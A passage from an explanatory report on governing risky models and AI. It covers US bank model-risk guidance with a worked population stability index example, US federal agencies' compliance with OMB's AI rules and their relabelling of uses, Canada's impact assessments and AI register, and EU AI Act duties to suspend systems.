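| Low risk | 50% | 1% |
| Medium risk | 30% | 4% |
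| High risk | 20% | 10% |

On average, the model predicts that 3.7% of borrowers will default, or 37 from each month's loans.

The bank lists the model in its inventory, a record of every model it uses, is developing or has recently retired. Under SR 11-7, the entry should name the people responsible and give the model's purpose, its inputs, any limits on its use and how long it is likely to remain valid. For example, if the bank built the model on data about people who work for an employer, it might state in the entry that the model must not be used for self-employed applicants.

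Before the model goes live, a validator who did not build it and has no stake in the result examines its assumptions, tests it on loans that were not used to build it and feeds it extreme values. The Federal Reserve and OCC call this kind of criticism "effective challenge" and say it takes incentives, competence and enough influence to get people to act on a serious fault.

Once the model is running, staff monitor incoming applications and compare predictions with outcomes, which takes a long time. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender that takes on 100 customers with a predicted default rate of 5% and checks a year later whether about five have defaulted. Even then the result is weak evidence. The lender would see ten or more defaults about 3% of the time if the prediction was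 right, and only 55% of the time if the true rate was twice as high. SR 11-7 therefore also recommended early-warning measures, and the share of borrowers who miss their first payment could serve as one.

Outcomes also reveal only one kind of mistake. A lender that refuses the riskiest applicants never learns which of them would have repaid.

Staff can correct a model's output by hand, either for one applicant (an override) or for a whole group (an overlay). For example, if a large employer closes its factory in a town, the bank might use an overlay to raise the predicted default rate for everyone there by half until it has new data.

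Internal auditors then verify that the inventory is complete, that validations took place on time and that staff respected the limits. In this example, they could search the approved loans for any made to self-employed borrowers.

### What changed in April 2026

SR 26-2 keeps the main parts of this system, including effective challenge, validation, monitoring and comparison with outcomes. It still covers models that a bank buys from a supplier. But it is less specific about who must do what, and how often.

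| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Regular review | Every model at least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Validators | Generally people who neither build nor use the model | Rigour counts for more than organisational structure |
| Power to limit a model | Control staff should have the authority to restrict its use | Experts should have the standing to effect change |
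| Overrides | Track them and analyse the reasons | Not mentioned |
| Computer code | Control and log every change | Not mentioned |
| Board of directors | Ultimately responsible | Not mentioned |
| Internal audit | Should assess the whole framework | Assesses it where the bank gives audit a role |

SR 26-2 has little legal force of its own. The agencies state that it contains no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act if poor model management breaks a law or is an unsafe or unsound banking practice. SR 11-7 was also guidance, but it called for all banks to align their policies with its "supervisory expectations". Its covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), applied it to every bank the Federal Reserve supervised.

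The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's handbook for examiners on the subject and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

### The population stability index

Neither text sets a number at which a bank must act, so each bank chooses its own. The most common measure in credit risk is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the current distribution of scores with the one the model was built on. Michigan's sepsis alarm could have used a control chart of patients above one threshold, but the PSI takes in every score band:

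PSI = sum over all bands of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

Suppose that the invented bank's latest borrowers are 35% low risk, 30% medium risk and 35% high risk.

| Band | Expected | Actual | Difference | ln(actual/expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.15 | −0.357 | 0.054 |
| Medium risk | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High risk | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.560 | 0.084 |

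The index is about 0.14. The two factors always have the same sign, so a fall in one band cannot cancel out a rise in another.

By custom, a population stability index below 0.10 requires no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for an investigation, and a value above 0.25 may mean the bank has to rebuild the model. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these cut-offs to an example in a 1994 work by Lewis, who also named the index. Lewis did not derive them from a size of loss or a rate of false alarms. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) also notes that people use them without reference to false alarms or missed changes.

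The number of borrowers strongly affects how often the index gives a false alarm. In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues, 50 borrowers in ten bands produced an index of 0.25 or more 24% of the time although nothing had changed. With 500 borrowers this practically never happened. Potgieter and colleagues also object that large samples miss real changes, since 500 borrowers with a true index of 0.10 reached 0.25 only 0.03% of the time. This is less serious than it seems, because a true value of 0.10 on Lewis's scale calls for an investigation, not a new model.

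More seriously, the index does not measure harm. Suppose a bank has a million borrowers in the same three bands. If 125,000 of them move from the low-risk band to the high-risk one, the index is 0.097, just under the first cut-off. At the predicted rates, the bank would have 11,250 more defaults a year, on top of the usual 37,000. If 150,000 borrowers instead move from high risk to low risk, the index is 0.247, although the bank should expect 13,500 fewer defaults. The improvement scores higher because the index uses the logarithm of the ratio between each band's new and old size, and the high-risk band shrinks to a quarter of its former size.

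The index can also rise when no borrower has changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. In their example, a new lender enters the market and looks up the whole population for its advertising. This adds an enquiry to everyone's file and moves some people into a riskier group for no good reason.

In a recession, by contrast, borrowers may look the same on paper while higher prices and interest rates make it harder for them to repay. If the default rate doubles in every band but the shares stay at 50, 30 and 20%, 74,000 of the million borrowers default and the index is zero.

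A bank should therefore watch the average predicted default rate and early missed payments alongside the index. The predicted rate would have revealed the 125,000 riskier borrowers, and missed payments would give the first sign of the recession. Potgieter and colleagues propose replacing the index with a test in which the bank first decides how large a shift it can tolerate, for example five percentage points in any band. With the invented default rates, a shift within that limit cannot change the average predicted rate by more than 0.45 points. This links the threshold to a loss, unlike the customary cut-offs, but the test still cannot detect borrowers who behave differently from past borrowers with the same score.

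### From a breached threshold to withdrawal

At 0.14 the invented bank should investigate, and the right response depends on what it finds.

| Finding | Response | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| A credit bureau now counts enquiries differently | Correct the input and recalculate recent scores | The whole model, once the input is right |
| A new broker sends applicants unlike those in the training data | Tighter limits: staff decide the broker's cases by hand | The model, for all other applicants |
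| Medium-risk borrowers miss more early payments than expected | Overlay: raise their predicted default rate from 4% to 6% | The model, with adjusted output |
| Predictions are wrong in every band and recalibration does not help | Replacement | The old model under tight limits, or decisions by staff |

The second response is to suspend part of the system and make those decisions manually. Kill functions in trading can also stop one algorithm and leave the rest running, but a bank has much more time to decide what to stop. If medium-risk borrowers default at 6% instead of 4%, the bank loses six more loans from each month's lending, so at $5,000 a loan, waiting a month costs $30,000.

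A bank does not have to go through the stages in order. If the model treats monthly income as annual income, for example, the bank should stop using it that day. Under SR 11-7, a bank that found significant deficiencies in a model during validation was to bar it or allow it only "under very tight constraints". SR 26-2 lists overlays, adjustment and redevelopment as possible responses and leaves the choice to the bank's policy.

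Overlays are convenient, and a bank can come to depend on them. If it renews the two-point overlay every quarter for a year, its reports may look accurate while the underlying model is still wrong. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned in 2011 that cautious adjustments were no excuse for failing to improve a model. They also considered it a bad sign if overrides consistently improved the results. A bank can guard against this dependence by giving each overlay an end date and comparing outcomes with both the unadjusted and adjusted predictions.

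SR 11-7 also came close to setting a restart condition for a revised model. The bank was to test the old and new versions against the same outcomes, and if the new one did no better, it probably needed further changes before it could replace the old one. SR 26-2 generally expects validation before first use but omits this side-by-side test. It also omits SR 11-7's advice to have a contingency plan in case a supplier's model becomes unavailable.

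### The workflow around the model

The 2011 guidance treated the incoming data and the reports to managers, as well as the formula, as parts of the model. It also recommended that banks check the links between their computer systems. A bank that followed it would have had a good chance of noticing a scoring server that still had old code, the kind of mistake that ruined Knight. SR 26-2 still covers data quality, misuse of a sound model and models that depend on the same data, but it omits the checks on code and system links.

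Neither text covers the whole path of an application. A bank's credit model could be accurate while a separate rule rejects everyone whose address differs from the credit bureau's record, including people with good scores who have just moved. SR 26-2 excludes "deterministic rule-based processes" with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind their design or use, so the address rule is probably outside its scope. A rule that rejects anyone whose repayments would exceed 40% of their income is harder to classify, because the bank may have based the 40% limit on default statistics.

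Under this definition, Amsterdam's Smart Check and the sepsis alarm would count as models, but HMRC's matching of passenger records, the Australian penalty software and Knight's order router probably would not. The agencies add that a bank's general risk management should determine the controls for anything SR 26-2 leaves out, but the bank then has to recognise for itself that a simple rule can do as much harm as a complicated model.

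People can also change the result after the model has run. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a marketing scorecard whose population and outcomes look stable, although the agent who makes the sales call may affect the result. Similarly, a fraud model's results could depend on whether the staff who answer calls from customers with blocked cards are overworked. The bank would see this problem in its waiting times, but the model's accuracy would not change.

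SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". Under this definition, wrongly refusing an applicant counts as model risk only if the bank loses business or money as a result. The 2011 definition was broader, but its examples also concerned harm to the bank. Other laws protect borrowers, for instance against discrimination, so a bank that wants to find wrongful refusals has to look for them separately.

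### Generative and agentic systems

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out several steps on its own. An agent might read a customer's complaint, look up the payment and issue a refund. The agencies excluded these systems because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, such as credit scores produced by machine learning. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the general expectations for risk management still apply to the excluded systems.

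In April the agencies said they would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI, including these systems. In July the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. Supervisors had meanwhile started asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group of state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners. By October regulators were stepping up efforts to contain the risks, according to six people familiar with the matter cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

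The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), the most detailed response, announced a framework for the agency's examiners on 4 November. The framework covers systems that banks already use. The OCC now calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence", following a presidential order.

The framework in OCC (2026) bases risk on the consequences of a failure, how much authority the bank has given the system and how closely people oversee it. Its example is a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. This is a better starting point for analysing a workflow than the definition in SR 26-2, which would probably exclude the agent because it is simple.

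The framework also covers suspending an agent. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may write down which data an agent can use, what it can do and when staff should review its work or suspend it. For agents with more autonomy or more serious consequences, the bank may also test how it would detect a failure, suspend the agent, keep the service going and recover. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. For example, an agent that handles 99.9% of refunds correctly could still send one very large payment to the wrong account.

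Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no expectations for banks and does not require them to assess themselves against it. Less is known about the banks' own controls. CRA found that banks were revisiting how they manage models in general, and the OCC observes that they continue to deploy AI for purposes nobody had previously considered.

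### The argument over lighter guidance

Supporters of the new approach argue that the old one made banks too cautious. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article, distinguishes the risk of using bad models from the risk of not using models at all. If a bank delays a better fraud model by six months over paperwork, its customers lose money in the meantime.

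A risk-based approach also makes better use of scarce staff. Suppose a bank has 300 models and ten validators, who each work 45 weeks a year. If they divide their time equally, each model gets a week and a half. If they spend ten weeks on each of the 30 most important models, the others still get almost three days each. This split is sensible as long as the bank has ranked its models correctly, but a model wrongly ranked as minor may go unexamined for years unless it has a fixed review date.

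Under SR 11-7, however, banks were already expected to match their effort to a model's risk rather than treat all models equally, and the annual review could simply confirm earlier work. The agencies could have relaxed the annual review and kept the rest. Letting control staff restrict a faulty model takes little effort, as does keeping a record of overrides.

Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners have tools they can use for generative and agentic AI without new rules. Critics reply, as in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, that banks have had to work out too much for themselves. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that a group of attorneys general wants Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

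Losing supervisory criticism may matter more than any single omission. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC also issued a final rule on unsafe practices and formal findings that banks must correct. The OCC (2026) said the rule aims to focus supervisors on the most significant risks. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

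The critics have a strong point about credit models. An examiner who sees that a bank has not investigated an index of 0.14 has found a weakness, but hardly an unsafe practice. Proving the model wrong may take another year of default data, and by then the hypothetical bank will have made 12,000 more loans.

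## United States and Canadian rules for government agencies

American regulators largely let a bank decide what to do about a weak model. On paper, federal agencies have a firmer rule for their own use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend money and run their programmes, set the rule in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards around their riskiest uses of AI, and had to stop any use that still lacked them.

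Since 2019, Canada has instead required federal departments to answer a questionnaire about each automated system, and the score determines which safeguards the system needs. In both Canada and the United States, the people who want to use a system also provide most of the information about how dangerous it is.

### What makes AI "high-impact"

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, someone's civil rights, safety or access to credit, housing or government services. OMB also lists purposes it presumes to be high-impact, including deciding whether a person remains eligible for a benefit, detecting fraud against government services, screening job applicants, diagnosing patients and identifying criminal suspects. A use can be high-impact even if a person oversees the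 decision.

The principal basis for a decision is hard to identify when the decision passes through several steps. In the invented benefit check, the model flags 2,880 people a month and caseworkers clear 57% of the flags. The agency could argue that it stops payments because of what caseworkers find in the payroll record, not because of the score. But the model flagged all 1,251 people who lose their payments, and only people it flags are at risk of losing them.

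Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, would prefer to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That question is much easier to answer, she says in *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, an article on the federal technology news site FedScoop. Her test would clearly include the benefit check, but it would also include the search tool a caseworker uses to find the file, so OMB would need another way to leave out trivial uses.

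M-25-21 also excludes software that follows only rules written by people. It would probably not cover the Australian penalty software, although that software cancelled people's income without the judgement the law required. When a system does contain AI, the requirements apply only to its AI functions. An agency could therefore comply fully even if a non-AI part of the system sends letters to the wrong address.

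### The minimum practices

For each high-impact use, an agency must follow seven practices. The last column applies them to the benefit check.

| Practice | What M-25-21 requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes, and a plan to reduce risks | Run the model on last year's recipients and count the wrong flags |
| Impact assessment | A written account of purpose, data, effects and costs, with an independent review | Compare the model with the checks caseworkers already make |
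| Monitoring | Tests and periodic human review, where feasible, to find harm and changes in the system, data or context | Notice that the ineligible share has fallen from 1% to 0.5% |
| Training | Regular training specific to the system | Teach caseworkers that most flags are wrong |
| Human oversight | Suitable oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe | Block any payment suspension that no caseworker has reviewed |
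| Appeals | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate | Let a person dispute a payment suspension without a 14-page form |
| Feedback | A way for users and the public to comment, where appropriate | Ask recipients whether they understood the letter |

The impact assessment would have helped HMRC with its Child Benefit checks. The reviewer must be someone in the agency who did not help develop the system, and a named person must sign to accept the risk. HMRC had no senior official responsible for its scheme and made no formal risk assessment when it moved the payroll check.

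The testing requirement is weaker because OMB asks for tests under expected conditions, so an agency could pass without a stress test. The benefit check might do well on last year's cases but still leave people waiting almost two years for a review if the volume doubled.

Many agencies also test software they did not build. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), contractors were involved in developing 72% of the fully deployed systems whose developer is identified in the 2025 records. If an agency cannot see the code, the model or the data, M-25-21 lets it test the system by sending it queries or by giving the supplier test data and obtaining the results.

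Agencies should not rely on a supplier's own description of its system. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing*, examined 39 standard fact sheets that AI companies filled in for American state and local governments. The answers often lacked the detail about design and evaluation that a buyer needs, partly because companies treated the form as marketing and worried about legal risk. The researchers still found the fact sheets useful for starting a conversation with a supplier.

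Human oversight needs staff, as the British case showed. In October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture said cuts had made keeping a person in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). M-25-21 calls for oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" but sets no minimum number of reviewers and no limit on how many cases each one handles.

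### Three ways to avoid the practices

**A waiver** is the most demanding option. It exempts a specific application from one or more practices. Only the agency's Chief AI Officer can grant one, and the officer cannot delegate the decision. The officer must explain in writing why following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must then report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and publish a summary. Some agencies add their own conditions. The National Archives, for example, will grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

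A pilot is exempt from the practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer has certified it. People should still be able to opt out where possible, and the agency should still apply the practices where practicable.

**Deciding that a use is not high-impact** takes the least effort. If the use is in a category presumed to be high-impact, an appropriate official notifies the Chief AI Officer in writing that it does not meet the definition. OMB sees the reasoning only if it asks. None of the seven practices then applies, whereas a waiver might remove just one.

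M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary of each such decision and each waiver, as far as law and policy allow. But the detailed instructions in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) set out a procedure and deadline only for waivers.

### How an agency would stop a use

M-25-21 requires agencies to have a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that performs badly, but it contains no model plan. Its provisions imply roughly the following sequence for the benefit check:

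1. The agency finds that a practice is missing. Suppose nobody has set up monitoring of wrong flags.
2. The Chief AI Officer considers whether there are grounds for a waiver. A shortage of analysts would hardly qualify unless monitoring would seriously disrupt critical work.
3. Without a waiver, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". It stops the scoring and the flags, while the rest of the benefit system continues.
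4. The agency sets up the monitoring and documents it. The restart condition is compliance with M-25-21.
5. If the agency cannot reduce the risk properly, it must give up the use permanently.

The sequence separates suspending a system from withdrawing it, which many organisations fail to do. But M-25-21 does not name the official who gives the order or set a time limit for carrying it out. It also does not require a fallback or specify what should happen to people whose payments the agency has already stopped. HMRC suspended its Child Benefit checks and left thousands of people without money for weeks, and an American agency could do the same without violating the memorandum.

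OMB's reporting form doesn't fill these gaps. It has nine questions about each deployed high-impact use, seven of them multiple choice. One is about whether the system has an appropriate fail-safe, but none covers how staff would switch the system off or what they would use instead. M-25-21 also doesn't require agencies to report harmful failures to an outside authority, which European Union law requires of some users of AI.

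### What changed from the 2024 memorandum

M-25-21 replaced OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which the Biden administration issued in March 2024. The new memorandum keeps many of the same safeguards, so agencies had about two years to prepare for the April 2026 deadline.

The definition changed more. The earlier rules covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting rights or safety. A score that a caseworker reads along with other evidence significantly influences the outcome but may not be a principal basis for it.

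The 2024 memorandum also let agencies ask for more time. Biometric Update's *Federal departments, agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy* reports that agencies unable to meet that year's December deadline had to apply by 15 October 2024. M-25-21 contains no extensions, so an agency that was not ready in April 2026 could comply only by stopping its use of the system, obtaining a waiver or showing that an exemption applied.

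### What happened in April 2026

US federal agencies must list their uses of AI in a yearly inventory. The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings counted 445 high-impact uses (12%), compared with 351 (about 16%) that agencies had labelled as affecting rights or safety in 2024. The Department of Veterans Affairs alone declared 215, including some it was still developing or testing, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*.

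More than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Agencies had to submit these records by late December 2025, so the figure mainly describes their position about three months before the safeguards were due.

In April, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The table shows some of the results.

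| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the safeguard questions for 90 deployed high-impact uses; moved four others back to development or retired them |
| Labor | Said it had "paused or discontinued" any use below the standard, without giving a number |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot; gave no information about appeals for its other two high-impact uses |
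| NASA | Said it had removed uses that did not comply; its one high-impact use still had no independent review |
| Energy | Relabelled two deployed uses as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled one use; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Transportation and Commerce | Had published no update |

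These records give no government-wide total for waivers or for uses that agencies stopped. FedScoop found one clear example of a waiver, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Department of Energy had waived the tool's independent review, although it classed the tool as not high-impact and so did not need a waiver. The inventory marks roughly 325 uses, about 9% of the total, as retired, but agencies retire software for many reasons, and most of these uses were not high-impact.

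The inventory contains 110 uses that fell into a category presumed to be high-impact but that agencies had decided were not. If waivers are as rare as they seem, the definition excused far more uses from the practices than the waiver procedure did. Brookings also matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that agencies had downgraded 32 of them and upgraded only eight. In more than half of the downgrades, the reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. The Justice Department used nine of the 32 in law enforcement.

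Some of the 110 decisions are surely correct. The two uses that the Department of Energy relabelled in April, for example, were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant that is not normally the basis for decisions about anyone's rights. The number alone can't show how many of the others were attempts to avoid work.

### Homeland Security's late inventory

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has more than 50 high-impact uses, many of them in immigration enforcement. One is Mobile Fortify, an app officers use to photograph a person and search for a biometric match. FedScoop reported that officers were using the app in January 2026, before Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had finished the impact assessment.

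DHS published its update in July, more than three months after the deadline. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), DHS had by then answered most of the questions about safeguards. But the public cannot tell from the inventory whether DHS stopped the uses with incomplete safeguards in April or kept them running while it completed the safeguards. A long partial government shutdown that spring may explain some of the delay in publishing, but it would not justify running a system without the safeguards.

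Some of the changes meant that the rules no longer applied to certain uses. ICE had operated a licence-plate reader since September 2025. In the July inventory it described the tool as a pilot and deleted the answers about safeguards, all of which had previously read "in-progress". Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason, and also removed its earlier answers. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said that "the file gets thinner" whenever DHS decides a system is less risky.

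A tool that has operated for ten months is hard to describe as a pilot "of limited scale and duration". If ICE did reduce its use to a small trial, it could have explained this in one sentence in the inventory.

DHS also ended some uses. ICE retired its Hurricane Score, which since 2019 had rated people awaiting immigration decisions from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. It also retired a tool for screening job applications that it had introduced only in January. The inventory does not link either retirement to the April deadline, so the retirements are weak evidence that the duty to stop worked.

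The Transportation Security Administration reclassified its screening tool, Answer Engine, as high-impact, which shows that a review can produce a result that is inconvenient for the agency. The agency then declared the appeals requirement "not applicable", although Bowman thinks the tool could lead to someone being detained or stopped from travelling.

Levinson-Waldman and Stafford conclude in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that DHS and ICE have not met even the administration's minimal standards of openness. According to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026), a new DHS policy introduced in October lets the department's Chief AI Officer waive any requirement in its AI directive, including the list of prohibited uses.

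### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in 2019 under the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration. Before a department uses a system, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the decision, the people it affects, the data and the software.

The answers lead to one of four levels. The table gives the main requirements in the original directive.

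| Level | Expected effects | Peer review | Who may decide | Contingency plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Brief and reversible | None | Software alone | Not required |
| II | Short-term and probably reversible | One expert | Software alone | Not required |
| III | Lasting and hard to reverse | One expert | A person must make the final decision | Required |
| IV | Permanent and irreversible | Two experts | A person must make the final decision | Required |

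A department could publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of using the experts. It had to monitor results at every level. The contingency plan is a fallback for when the system is unavailable. M-25-21 does not require one for any use.

The questionnaire assigns risk points for features that make harm more likely or more serious, and mitigation points for safeguards such as consultation and checks on data quality. A system is Level II if it scores above 25% of the available risk points, Level III above 50% and Level IV above 75%. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it may reduce its risk score by 15%.

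Suppose the benefit check gets 56% of the risk points and 70% of the mitigation points. Its score stays at 56%, which makes it a Level III system, so a caseworker must make each final decision and the agency needs a contingency plan. If the agency documents a few more safeguards and gets 82% of the mitigation points, the score becomes 56 × 0.85 = 47.6%, which lowers the system to Level II, where the software may stop payments by itself.

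The same would happen to any system that scores between 50% and about 58%. This is reasonable if the additional safeguards protect people as well as a caseworker would. In the benefit check, caseworkers prevent 1,584 wrongful payment suspensions of eligible people every month, and better paperwork would not prevent them. The Treasury Board has amended the directive several times since 2019, so a department has to check the requirements and the scoring against the version in force.

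### What Canada's public register leaves out

In November 2025 Canada published its first government-wide AI register, with 409 systems from 42 institutions. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, read every entry to see how departments described their data, procedures and the role of staff.

About 86% of the systems are for government employees. The entries mostly describe what the software can do and how much time it saves, but rarely how a department trains its staff to interpret the results or recognise a failure. Almost a quarter of the entries do not specify what data the system uses, and many list no limitations or possible errors.

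The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool helps to identify high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register, but its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review a match. The same software could be used in a workflow where officers may ignore a match or in one where a match automatically leads to a search, and a reader cannot tell which applies.

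The researchers also found few completed impact assessments in the register. They cite an earlier count in which only 4% of 303 automated government tools (about 12) had a public assessment. The directive may have worked better than this suggests, because some of those tools may not have needed an assessment. Departments may also have completed assessments without publishing them, although outsiders can't check the scores in those.

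Some systems may be missing altogether. Chinook, a tool that Canada's immigration department has used in processing visa and permit applications, does not appear under that name, although lawyers and researchers have raised concerns about it for years. Das and colleagues could not tell whether the department had left it out or described it differently.

The study covers only what departments wrote, so a department with a one-line entry may still train its staff very well. The American inventory does include questions about training, monitoring and appeals for high-impact uses, but its multiple-choice answers would not explain what happens to a Fuzzy Search match either.

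### Should agencies classify their own systems?

Critics object that agencies have an interest in whether a system is labelled high-impact. The label requires tests and paperwork and may lead to an order to stop using the system, and the officials who would have to do this work help decide whether the label applies.

In January 2026 the Small Business Administration (SBA), which supports loans to small firms, signed a $300,000 contract with the data company Palantir for a pilot to look for fraud in pandemic assistance loans. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency's inspector general considered this a high-impact use, but managers disagreed, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent.

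The SBA's answer should depend on what happens to a borrower between the flag and the end of the investigation. The managers might argue that a flag only starts an investigation, but HMRC's passenger records were also only supposed to start an enquiry, and HMRC stopped people's payments on the first day. The SBA was poorly prepared to examine this because it had no process for identifying high-impact uses, its AI governance board had never met, and the pilot was missing from its inventory. GAO, the audit office of Congress, had separately recommended that the SBA set up procedures for reporting its uses of AI. The SBA has accepted all of the inspector general's recommendations.

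The way an agency interprets the rules can also exempt a whole category of uses. OMB presumes that AI for screening job applicants is high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, advised that tools supporting the evaluation of applicants are probably not high-impact. The two positions are compatible, because the presumption applies only if the AI is a principal basis for the decision. But a manager with 2,000 applications may read only the 50 that the software ranks highest, in which case the ranking has largely decided the outcome for the other 1,950.

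One argument against central approval is that agencies know their own workflows best. An outsider who reads "AI-assisted colonoscopy review" cannot tell whether a doctor examines every image or only those the software has marked. Central approval of more than 3,600 uses would also be slow, and reviewers with little time would probably check mainly whether the forms were complete.

This is a strong argument for having agency staff describe the workflow, but a much weaker one for letting them make the final decision on what the description means. HMRC's staff knew exactly where they had moved the payroll check, and Australia's employment department had people who knew the software and people who knew the law, but their knowledge did not protect claimants in either country.

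An outside reviewer who spent two days on each of the 110 uses that agencies excused from the presumed categories would finish in 220 working days, or about a year. For each use, the reviewer could follow ten real cases through the workflow and ask what would have happened to those people without the AI. OMB could start this without a new rule, because M-25-21 already requires Chief AI Officers to hand over these decisions when OMB asks for them.

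## The European Union's AI Act: serious incidents and the duty to suspend use

The European Union's AI Act goes further than the American rules when a system fails. It will require companies and public bodies to report the worst failures and to stop using a system once they have reason to think it may endanger people's health, safety or rights.

The Act has been in force since August 2024, but its duties start in stages. It bans a few uses of AI and sets its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists as high-risk some systems that control access to essential services, such as credit scoring that can prevent a person from getting a loan. Software that helps decide who gets a welfare benefit is also high-risk. In July 2026 the EU postponed most of the duties for such systems, so nobody has yet had to suspend one under the Act.

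### What the provider and the deployer must do

The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses it. A city that buys its benefit software is a deployer, while a city that builds its own, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check, has the duties of both provider and deployer. A national market surveillance authority enforces the rules.

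| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Collects and analyses data on the system's performance after the sale | Monitors the system on the basis of the provider's instructions |
| Logs | Builds in automatic logging | Keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can override or stop it | Assigns people with enough competence, training, authority and support |
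| Signs of a risk | Investigates and corrects, disables or withdraws the system | Informs the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspends use |
| Serious incident | Reports it to the authority and investigates | Informs the provider immediately, then the authority and others |

Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to halt it "in a safe state", for example with a stop button. European trading rules require a similar kill function. A safe state is harder to define for a benefit system, because halting the software does not restore the payments it has already stopped.

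The overseers must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) notes that staff may also follow that advice to reduce their own responsibility. An official who stops a system becomes responsible for the delay, so a stop button may go unused unless managers have agreed beforehand when to press it.

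Before first using a high-risk system, public bodies and some private deployers, including banks that use credit scores, must assess its effects on fundamental rights. The assessment covers the process in which the system is used, the intended period of use, the people affected, the likely harms, and what the deployer will do if they occur, so it is close to an analysis of the whole workflow. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lets deployers refer to their data protection assessment instead of repeating parts of it. This saves work, but a city that mostly reuses answers about data storage will learn little about what happens to a refused applicant.

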